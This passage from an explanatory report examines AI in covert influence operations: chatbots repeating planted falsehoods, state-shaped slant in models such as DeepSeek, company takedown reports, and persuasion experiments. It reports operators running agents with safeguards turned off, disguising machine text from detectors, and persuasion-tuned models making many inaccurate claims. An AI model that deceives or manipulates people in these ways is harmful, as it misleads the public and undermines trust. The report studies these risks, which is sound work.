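These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The choice of questions probably matters most. GDI tested only questions on which chatbots were likely to fail, while Alyukov and colleagues included claims that anyone could debunk with a search. The definitions probably matter next most, because citing a state source can be proper. For example, a user who asks what Moscow says about a battle should get a link to Moscow's statement.

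Some of the work is also hard for outsiders to check. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard's March 2025 report did not publish its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and did not separate claims that chatbots repeated from claims they flagged as disinformation. Their own study used only 13 distinct questions, and repeating each one 32 times does not broaden the range of subjects.

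None of these tests used a representative sample of the questions people ask chatbots, so they don't show how often an ordinary user encounters Russian propaganda in the answers. Google made this objection to NPR's questions, calling them "rare". The company is probably right, though it has an interest in saying so.

Unlike most audits, NPR's also checked the first page of ordinary search results for the same questions. Chatbots left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse than the links, and Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time. So people who would otherwise use a search engine may be less likely to come across an unchallenged falsehood if they ask a chatbot, but more likely to if they read only the AI summary.

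Publicity may help the Pravda network a little. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a Paris organisation that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the network's sites could push those sites up the search rankings, because search engines tend to promote pages that others link to.

Chatbots can also get around the restrictions that open societies do place on foreign information. The European Union has banned several Russian state outlets since 2022. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Circumvent EU Sanctions on Russian State Media* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders found ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would still reproduce these outlets' content for users in the EU. Someone who asks for RT's articles knows what they are getting, so the unlabelled citations that ISD found are more of a problem. In one case, ChatGPT cited an RT article from an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it.

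### A false accusation in Texas

The best-documented case of a covert operation reaching chatbots came shortly before the 2026 midterms. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day before X suspended the account. Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, which had spread a similar false claim about Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in 2024.

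The next morning NewsGuard asked several AI products about the accusation. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, and the AI Overview above Google's search results all repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for election information in September.

This can only have happened through live search or something like it, because nobody retrains a model overnight. It also looks like a data void, since the story was a day old and had hardly any reliable coverage. In Lead Stories' fact check, *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026), the real former student said that he was not the man in the video. The fact check is dated 21 October, the same day as NewsGuard's test, so the dates do not show which came first.

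But a data void does not explain everything. The pages that AI Overview cited did not mention the accusation, so the product was not just repeating a bad source. The wording of the question may have contributed. NewsGuard asked whether someone had accused Talarico, and by then a video contained that accusation. A good answer needed to say so and add that the accusation was unsupported, which is harder than answering yes or no.

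Chatbots could not have settled the matter by examining the video either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, in which most chatbots failed to recognise AI-generated images, audio and video, even when they had made the material themselves. The same chatbots consistently rejected familiar conspiracy theories about elections. They handled old lies much better than new ones, which helps an operation that invents a new story for each campaign.

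It is unknown whether Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. According to the Council's article, it may have benefited by accident. Lawfare, a website on national security and law, similarly distinguishes Storm-1516 from the Pravda network. In its account, Storm-1516's stories spread through so many sites that they eventually appear in search results, while the Pravda network is treated as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems.

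The Council's article also argues that a chatbot's answer carries more authority and reaches far more people than a social media post could. The claim about authority is plausible, but this case offers no evidence for the claim about reach. The video had a known audience of 850,000, but nobody has published how many people asked a chatbot about it that morning.

### Models built in China

A government that controls the developer can influence answers more reliably than one that has to plant web pages. A developer that trains a model to satisfy China's chatbot rules often releases the same model abroad, where it keeps the effects of that training.

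Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. In the later rerun, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine current models in both languages. Some of its English answers used Communist Party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Chinese training text alone should mainly affect answers in Chinese, so the English result points towards choices by the developer. Pan and Xu reached a similar conclusion from Chinese models' refusals in English.

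*Do language models favor their home countries?*, also in the *Misinformation Review*, reports more mixed results. DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and an OpenAI model rated six world leaders from 1 to 5 on subjects such as the economy and human rights. DeepSeek rated Xi higher than the other three models did, and higher still in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. But it consistently rated President Macron of France above Xi, and it scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among countries and territories, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest, contrary to what Chinese propaganda officials would want.

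The two results are compatible, because the first compares DeepSeek with other models and the second compares DeepSeek's own ratings of different subjects. A model trained mostly on Western text can rate Taiwan favorably and still rate Xi higher than American models do. The ratings are also a crude test, because people are more likely to ask what happened in Xinjiang than to request a score for Xi's environmental policy. On subjects like Xinjiang, a refusal or omission may matter more than a warm tone. DeepSeek's written reasoning in the study regularly mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong, but its final answers did not.

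The study also found that when a model rated a leader more highly, it agreed more readily with flattering falsehoods about that leader. The link was weaker for hostile falsehoods, and DeepSeek blocked those about Macron as well as Xi. This kind of slant would do more to make a government look good than to smear an opponent.

A chatbot's country of origin is a weaker guide to its answers on other subjects. In ISD's test on the war in Ukraine, ChatGPT cited more Russian state sources than any other chatbot, including DeepSeek.

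These slants matter more as Chinese models spread. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported in November 2026 that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A company can retrain its copy, but it would first have to notice the slant, and a business that uses the model for restaurant orders has little reason to ask it about Tiananmen. Its customers have little reason to ask either, so few of them will see the slant. The slant would be a bigger concern in a research assistant that a school or newspaper built on the same model, because its users would be more likely to ask about such subjects.

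Developers in democracies steer their chatbots too. In May 2025 xAI acknowledged that a change the company called unauthorised had steered its chatbot Grok's answers towards South Africa's racial politics. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after users showed that it was producing historically inaccurate ones. Removing Russian propaganda from training data, as TildeOpen's developers did, is also a political choice, even if a defensible one.

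Owners do not always control what their chatbots say. Grok rated Ukraine's President Zelensky very highly in the study of world leaders, although Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had been publicly criticising him. In the Grok and Gemini cases, users complained, journalists reported it, and the companies backed down within days. Complaints from foreign users are unlikely to persuade a Chinese company to let its model discuss Tiananmen freely, because doing so would break Chinese law. Foreign businesses can still retrain an open-weight copy, but most people who use DeepSeek's own app get only the answers the company allows.

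## How many people do these operations reach, and what do investigators miss?

Most of the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed in 2026 seem to have reached very few people. A handful got into newspapers or onto the radio, and one got into an argument in European politics. Neither company can count an operation's whole audience, so they rate its spread on the Breakout Scale and add whatever figures they can see.

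The table lists the 16 operations the companies rated that year. The ratings for Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark come from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, and the rest come from the companies' own reports.

| Operation | Sponsor | Output | Observed audience | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese data-centre posts | Probably a contractor for provincial governments | Comments and comic strips | Little or no engagement | 1 |
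| Chinese tariff and technology posts | Unknown, possibly police | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Kenyan political posts | Unknown, domestic | Posts in batches of 50 | None outside the network | 1 |
| LKM's fake news sites | Unknown clients | 8,913 articles on about 70 sites | Little engagement | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Turkish firm, client unknown | About 1,000 fake accounts | Millions of views by the firm's own count, many artificial | 2 |
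| MEK-aligned network | Iranian exile group | Posts, videos, live chats | Unconfirmed | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Unknown, very likely Russian | Website, posts, Telegram channels | Few views, but 10,000–20,000 followers on a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
| Iranian propaganda bodies | Iranian state | Material in six languages | Channels close to the Revolutionary Guards carried it | 3 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE officials | About 300 fake accounts, reports, testimony | Unconfirmed | 3 |
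| Bangladeshi fake news | Unknown | At least 300 stories | None found beyond the channels that posted them | 3 |
| Fish Food | Linked to Rybar | Posts and comments | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet in one batch | High 3 |
| No Bell | Unknown, probably Russian | Articles and Facebook pages | About 3,000 followers on one page, no readership figures for the articles | Low 4 |
| Trolling Stone (the Rudnev campaign) | Unknown | Articles and comments | A few hundred followers per page | Low 4 |
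| Central African radio | Russia's Politology network | Daily radio material | No listener figures | 4 |
| Bogus Bylines | Unknown, probably a hired firm | Almost 100 articles | Few comments or reactions | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Unknown, Russian | Over 60 articles, fake documents and audio | Press coverage, official denials, a politician's response | 5 |

OpenAI published one rating that appears to cover both Chinese campaigns. The false video about James Talarico, which got more than 850,000 views in a day, is not included because neither company rated it.

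Ratings have risen since 2024. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published that May, scored above 2, but ten of the 16 in the table did. Johnson's statement that few campaigns rise above 1 or 2 no longer fits the published cases. Some operators may have got better at finding readers, but the change could also come from which cases the companies choose to publish.

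The companies also apply the scale loosely. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi fake news in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, although it found no audience beyond those channels. It put the Malaysian network, which showed much the same pattern, in Category Two. A rating of 3 rather than 2 is therefore weak evidence that an operation reached more people.

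Category Four requires only that mainstream media carry an operation's material. Trolling Stone was rated at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina ran some of its articles, even though its typical Facebook post got fewer than ten reactions.

Dark Clark's 5, the highest rating, depends largely on one politician, the far-right Polish member of the European Parliament who responded to the hoax about Peruvian schools. According to Huo, the politician suggested refusing entry to people who professed support for Stepan Bandera. The hoax therefore affected public debate, but this doesn't show how many people saw the story.

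Official denials are also weak evidence of a large audience. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the Dark Clark operators released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied the claim. Johnson treats such denials as a sign that a story has grown too big for officials to ignore, but a government facing protests has good reason to deny a rumour like that immediately, even if few people have heard it.

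### One prompt, six accounts

A single prompt in the Fish Food case provides the clearest evidence on what decides reach. A user linked to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827.

The larger account had about 700 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. It also got more views per follower, roughly one for every four followers compared with one for every 15. OpenAI concludes that follower numbers probably mattered more than the text being machine-written. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The tweets can't show whether human writers would have done better, because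 OpenAI had no human-written tweets from the same accounts to compare them with.

In the earlier attention example, an operator needed 100 planted items to match the reach of one honest item. In this batch, the most popular tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as the least popular.

The Chinese operator who documented the "cyber special operations" recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. This figure is more believable than most of the operator's claims, since people who write to impress their superiors have little reason to invent a failure.

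The Fish Food batch suggests that a post's chance of success depends mostly on the account that publishes it, so extra posts from an account with no followers have almost no chance of succeeding. A low success rate would make cheap text more valuable only if every new post had the same chance, so that ten times as many posts produced ten times as many successes.

### Where operators find an audience

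An operator can build a following slowly, as Rybar did with its main Russian-language Telegram channel, which has about 1.4 million subscribers. Buying an account that already has followers is quicker. The No Bell campaign's Facebook page "Kenya Watchtower" was previously called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from someone unconnected with the campaign. Three of No Bell's other Facebook pages were new and had almost no followers.

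Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, through FM radio, satellite and shortwave broadcasts, and global television. But RT and Sputnik would have had their audiences without Claude, so counting all their viewers as people reached by AI propaganda would greatly exaggerate what the model contributed. A large outlet's audience also doesn't see everything it publishes. One Telegram post that matched Claude's output exactly, on a channel in Sputnik's Moldovan network, had about 2,000 views.

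Operators without a broadcaster can reach a newspaper's audience by getting articles published there. Huo reports that in OpenAI's October cases, false stories placed in established media appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts. By publishing an article, an editor also vouches for its author. But the Bogus Bylines articles often drew few comments or reactions. Many readers never comment, so this doesn't prove that nobody read them, and only the outlets know how many people opened each page.

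Nimmo told KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* in 2024 that operators who can generate content will still struggle if they cannot put it in front of people in a credible way. He also warned that operations that fail for years can suddenly break out if nobody is watching. Dark Clark and the false video about Talarico suggest that this warning was right.

All these figures describe exposure. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the question of whether that exposure changes anyone's opinion as still open.

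### What providers and platforms each see

While an operation is being prepared, a model provider can see its instructions, drafts and sometimes staff evaluations, but Anthropic says it can't see what happens after the operation goes live. Investigators therefore usually search the internet for text that matches their model's output. They can easily miss posts that the operator edited, translated or published in a private group. They may also search after platforms have removed the accounts, as apparently happened in the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. As a result, the audience they observe is smaller than the real one.

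Social media platforms, by contrast, can see logins, deleted posts and how many people viewed each item, but they usually can't see which program wrote the text or who ordered it. Platforms and AI companies can help each other. OpenAI started investigating No Bell after a lead from Meta. AI companies also warn each other, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI told it about users who had kept returning after bans.

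Operators also divide their work between providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. The user behind No Bell asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. The Bangladeshi operator, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts, had Claude write at least 1,500 image prompts, probably for another company's model, since Claude could not generate images. A provider that finds only one part of an operation will tend to underestimate how much material the operation produced.

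Model providers can't see operators who run open-weight models privately, and platforms can't easily tell how those operators made their posts. Counts of AI-assisted operations are therefore too low, though nobody knows by how much.

The effect on estimates of reach is harder to judge. Operators who run their own models may be more skilled than those who write propaganda on an American company's computers. If so, estimates based on the published cases are too low. But CopyCop's operators probably ran their own models and still published the model's instructions on dozens of their sites, so operators who run private models aren't always competent.

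An operation's reach may be low partly because a provider closed its account before it could find readers. Anthropic says it disrupted the LKM network before it could build a genuine audience, but the timing only partly supports this explanation. LKM registered its sites in mid-2025, most of its fake X accounts date from that June and July, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards. The network therefore had at least four months to attract readers and apparently attracted hardly any.

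### Operators' claims and companies' choices

Investigators who took operators' reports to their superiors at face value would overestimate how many people the operations reached. Some of the Russian operators took credit for events they had not caused. The Istanbul company's dashboard showed millions of views for a senior Malaysian official's account, but the same software let its users choose how many artificial views each target should receive.

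The way companies choose which cases to publish has a similar effect. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse". Companies are more likely to publish an operation that reached a newspaper or impersonated an activist than one that produced 200 unremarkable comments and stopped. The average published case has therefore probably reached more people than the average case the companies found. Operations that nobody found could have reached more or fewer people than either.

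Companies also have an interest in what they publish. OpenAI, which needs data centres, published a report in June 2026 on Chinese accounts that criticised them. The company called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and compared the operation with earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth companies. It also described a related network that spread false claims about OpenAI itself.

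Scepticism about OpenAI's report is understandable. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* also said in its headline that the operation had "achieved basically nothing". A report like OpenAI's could encourage people to dismiss real residents as Chinese puppets when they object to a data centre. OpenAI's investigators said at an event the company hosted that they look for deception and hidden coordination and do not try to suppress legitimate debate.

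The published details mostly support the investigators. OpenAI acknowledged that the posts exploited existing public concerns, gave the operation the lowest possible rating, and said it had not shifted public opinion. A company trying to exaggerate the audience would probably not have done that. OpenAI's interests seem more likely to have affected how much attention it gave the case. A campaign of similar size against another industry might not have got its own report.

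The reports could also leave out whole categories of operator. None of the 16 operations in the table belongs to the US government, although the American military has run covert campaigns online before. The military may not use these companies' models for such work, or the companies may have missed it or not reported it. Without knowing which, nobody can use these reports to compare how much covert propaganda democracies and autocracies produce.

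### Recognising machine-written text

Outside researchers could avoid depending on providers if they had a reliable way to identify machine-written text themselves. OpenAI released a detection tool in January 2023 but withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. In the company's own tests, the tool caught 26% of machine-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones.

When most posts are written by people, even a fairly low false-alarm rate can make many of a detector's flags wrong. If 500 of 10,000 comments were machine-written, OpenAI's tool would flag 130 of them, along with 855 of the 9,500 human comments, so 87% of the comments it flagged would be human. A much better detector that caught 95% of the machine-written comments and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones would be right about five out of every six comments it flagged. Newer detectors are much better on long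 passages, but a 20-word comment gives them very little text to analyze.

Operators also try to disguise the text. No Bell and Trolling Stone removed em-dashes, and No Bell's user asked for the style of a human journalist. The test of CopyCop's articles could not identify the model that wrote them, even with thousands of full-length texts and several suspected models.

A perfect detector would not solve the problem either, because many ordinary people use chatbots to write their posts. It would flag a retired teacher who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a complaint about her electricity bill as well as a member of the Chinese team. Missed text makes estimates of machine-written propaganda too low, while false alarms and honest chatbot users make them too high. Because humans write the large majority of posts, a careless researcher is more likely to overestimate.

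People can overestimate the number of bots even without using software. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts alleged that Russian bots supporting Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Reform UK had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* (2026) examined these claims and found no notable decline in activity. This doesn't prove that all the accounts were genuine, since an operator could have been using computers elsewhere. But many people were evidently ready to believe that a large share of their political opponents online were Russian bots.

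### Losing access to platform data

Investigators usually expose networks by how they operate rather than by what they write. They look for accounts created on the same day, websites on shared servers, or articles published within minutes of each other. Platforms have made much of the data for this work harder to get.

Twitter ended free access to its data feed in early 2023, and the amount of data researchers needed then cost upwards of about $42,000 a month. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it also stopped publishing archives of the state-backed accounts it removed. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Academic and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, but most news organisations cannot.

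Research groups have shrunk as well. In 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory could measure how little engagement the pro-American network got because Twitter and Meta had given them data on the accounts. The Stanford group lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional investigations, though the university denied that it was shutting the group down. The US government has also closed some of its own units that tracked foreign influence.

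Access has improved in one respect, because European law now lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

With fewer outsiders looking, investigators will find fewer operations, so the published count will be too low. Audience figures could also be too low, since researchers without the old archives can measure only the posts that remain online, and platforms may have left those up because hardly anyone saw or reported them. Or the figures could be too high, since outsiders can't subtract the views that an operation's own accounts produced. OpenAI could not have compared the Fish Food tweets without the public view counts that X introduced in December 2022, but only X can estimate how many different people were behind the 150,000 views.

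## Does machine-written propaganda change minds or damage public debate?

In experiments, people often come to agree with machine-written propaganda after reading it, and talking to a chatbot changes their opinions more than reading an article does. Both effects are much less certain outside experiments, where most people never see the propaganda. Propaganda could also damage public debate without persuading anyone, for instance by making readers doubt true reports, but researchers have less evidence on that.

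### Reading an article

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, tested whether GPT-3 could match real propagandists. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They gave the model a sentence or two stating the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on other subjects to imitate. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated the main claims on four of the topics before reading any articles, as a control, and then read articles on the other two.

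| What people had read | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all 18 | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written prompts | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Better prompts, best of three articles on each topic | 52.7% |

The 18 unselected GPT-3 articles had about 83% of the originals' effect (19.1 points compared with 23). The 52.7% in the last row overstates the model's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles after seeing how readers had responded, while a propagandist has to choose before publishing.

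The large effects partly reflect the kind of claim tested. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. Most respondents had probably never heard this, so agreeing with it shows that they believed something they had just read, but not that they changed their politics.

Text quality was not much of an obstacle even with GPT-3, which is now several generations old. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another experiment, in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users and were slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them. The comparison of articles from DC Weekly, the fake American news site, likewise found almost no difference in persuasiveness after the site started using a model.

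### Talking to a chatbot

A model can also answer a reader's objections, which an article cannot do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested the persuasive effect of conversations with models, using 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no such conversation.

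A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people's views by an average of about 7 points along a scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained. These points can't be compared with the percentages in the GPT-3 study, because an average can move 10 points without many people crossing from disagreement to agreement.

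Some of the features that people worry about made little difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the argument to the individual | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, apparently the same size | 3.5 |

The small gain from personalisation is a reason to doubt the value of psychological profiling like GoLaxy's. But Hackenburg and colleagues used only people's stated opinions and basic facts such as age and party, so richer profiles might help more.

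The result most useful to a propagandist concerns a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. At each turn the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly as high as for a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o. An operator could easily run a model this small privately. But the second model was trained on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions before and after. A covert operation would have to obtain similar data, and its targets don't report their opinions this way.

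Greater persuasion came with lower accuracy. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points. It made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A participant would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

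The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims. A propagandist with enough selected facts may have little need to lie.

Chatbots can also change how people say they will vote. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss research on this in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast. David Rand, who studies persuasion at Cornell University, and his colleagues ran an experiment before the 2024 US election and published it in *Nature* in December 2025. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.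 Americans had probably already heard more about their candidates, so a chatbot would have less to add.

### From the survey to the feed

Everyone in these experiments received the propaganda, and most were paid for their attention. On social media, a post competes with posts from friends, sports coverage and other political content, and a reader can stop after a few words. Participants also gave their opinions immediately, before hearing the other side.

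Suppose an operator wants to influence 100,000 voters and 1% of them agree to a long political conversation. If the conversation moves those 1,000 people by 10 points, the average opinion of the whole group moves by 0.1 points. A month later, with 40% of the effect left, the shift is 0.04 points. An article with a 7-point effect would shift the average more than the conversation if just 2% of the voters read it.

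Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but averaged seven, so the conversations evidently held their interest. This does not show that people would start one with a stranger's chatbot. A government that controls a popular chatbot has a large advantage here over one that runs fake accounts, because the chatbot's users start the conversations themselves.

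Evidence from political advertising also suggests that the effects of machine-written propaganda are likely to be small. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, review a field experiment in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months. The adverts changed turnout only slightly. A separate analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections.

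An important difference between covert propaganda and advertising is that readers who don't know the propaganda's source can't discount it. American general elections are among the hardest places to change votes, because most voters already have a party and have heard a great deal about both candidates. Simon and Altay accept that AI-generated material might have more influence where there is little other information.

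### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The best study of a real foreign campaign is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis et al., 2023), which combined surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users with the posts from every account they followed. The researchers could then see whose feeds had contained posts from the agency's fake accounts and whether those users' opinions had changed between April and October 2016.

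One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of exposure to the Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

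In a sample of 1,496, one per cent is about 15 people. The study's totals imply that each had more than 30,000 Russian posts in their feed over the campaign, or roughly 140 a day, most of which they can't have read. Eady and colleagues could count only posts that might have appeared in a feed, not posts that people saw.

The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, their ideology, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their vote. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there was none, but for 17 of 18 measures of opinion, the data ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

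The estimated effect on the vote was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. On these figures, even a 0.78-point shift towards Trump from Twitter exposure alone would not have decided Wisconsin, which he won by 0.77 points. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so that shift among them comes to around 0.16 points across the adult population, or 0.33 points of margin if every switch took a vote from Clinton and gave it to Trump.

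The study is strong evidence that this campaign on this platform changed few votes, but weaker evidence about how such posts could affect other people. The most exposed users already favoured Trump and had little room to move further towards him. Exposure also wasn't random, so people who saw many Russian posts may have differed from the rest in ways the surveys missed.

The study also leaves out Facebook, where as many as 126 million people could have seen Russian material, and the emails stolen from the Democrats. If Russia changed the result in 2016, the emails are a more likely cause than the tweets, given how much attention the American media paid to them.

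A language model would have helped with problems such as the agency's awkward English, but it probably wouldn't have changed this distribution of readers. 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the posts in people's feeds, and by election day most exposure came through retweets by ordinary users. Extra text from the other 99% would have added very little.

### False agreement and AI personas

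A fake crowd can mislead people who never accept its arguments, as Farrell and Schneier's theory implies. A politician who sees what appear to be hundreds of voters angry about a data centre may conclude that supporting it is politically dangerous.

Kunst and colleagues argue that the danger remains when real supporters post messages that an app has reworded for them, because readers wrongly assume that these people reached their opinions independently. The argument is convincing but conceptual, and the paper does not measure how much such campaigns change people's estimates of public opinion. Researchers could test that fairly easily by asking people, before and after they see the posts, how many others they think share the view.

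Daniel Thilo Schroeder, one of Kunst's co-authors, led a related warning in *Science* in 2026 about "swarms" of AI personas. Older bots repeated a script, but each persona in a swarm would have its own history and memory. The personas would coordinate with each other and adapt to readers' reactions with little central direction. Schroeder and colleagues fear that this could turn occasional campaigns into permanent ones. The personas could join a community months before posting anything political.

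In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents to run networks of fake accounts. The agents were built on Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards turned off. They opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated the messages, with very little human involvement. The article describes the campaigns as crude, and it relies on unnamed US officials and on security researchers.

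These campaigns show that agents can do the work, including some of the account management that used to limit the savings from cheap text. But hundreds of new accounts talking to each other may convince nobody, so the effect that Schroeder and colleagues fear remains unconfirmed. The greater risk probably comes from personas that spend long enough in a small group for its members to trust them, as the MEK-aligned network's fake activist did on Telegram.

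### Doubting what is true

If any picture, recording or comment might be fake, people may stop believing genuine ones. In a small German experiment that Simon and Altay cite, watching a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated video of something that never happened) lowered people's trust in all types of media. Their trust stayed lower after the researchers told them the video was fake. Participants watched one short clip and the researchers did not test them again, so the effect could have disappeared within a day.

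People may also think more content is fake than really is. In *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, Motyl and Gurley cite a survey in which 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw election content they thought was AI-generated. The survey cannot show how often they were right. The viral claims that Russian bots went quiet after the strikes on Yandex suggest that at least some of this suspicion falls on real people.

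Misplaced doubt is harmful because readers are already more sceptical than they need to be. Simon and Altay describe a combined analysis of studies from 40 countries, with more than 194,000 participants, which found that people distinguish true news from false quite well. When they make mistakes, they more often reject true stories than accept false ones. Making them warier of everything would therefore lead them to reject more true stories.

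Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing a genuine scandal as fake. The benefit they gain is known as the *liar's dividend*. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real politicians' scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Claiming the story was misinformation won back some support, more than apologising or saying nothing did. The claim worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it did not reduce participants' general trust in the media.

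The excuse's failure against video was reassuring at the time, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available. People who have since seen many such videos might accept the excuse more readily, so the experiments would be worth repeating.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that politicians don't need AI to dismiss real evidence as fake. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, years before cheap voice cloning. They think people's trust in the politician matters more than whether a fake is technically possible. The results on written reports support this view, since anyone could always have invented a written story, but the results on video count against it, because the plausibility of a fake does seem to have mattered there.

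The liar's dividend also helps authoritarian governments at home. A government that controls the main news outlets can call a genuine video of a massacre an AI fake, and its people will have few ways to check.

### Crowding out and exhaustion

There is little direct evidence that machine-written text is crowding out reliable news. The 2016 figures are evidence against this, since even the average feed contained about 35 times as many posts from news media and politicians as from Russian accounts. Simon and Altay add that most people get political news from a few sources they know, so more material from unknown websites won't necessarily change what they read.

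This is less reassuring for people who get their news from comments, search results or group chats, where they choose their sources less deliberately. It also doesn't cover officials who have to read what the public sends them. The automated comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 took up staff time whether or not they persuaded anyone, and language models make such comments harder to group and discard.

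It is even harder to show that machine-written propaganda is making people tired of the news. In the Reuters Institute's annual surveys, which cover dozens of countries, 40% of people said in 2025 that they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. But the figure had already reached 38% in the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT came out. War, the pandemic and depressing politics are all more obvious explanations. If propaganda also contributes, nobody has separated its effect from theirs.

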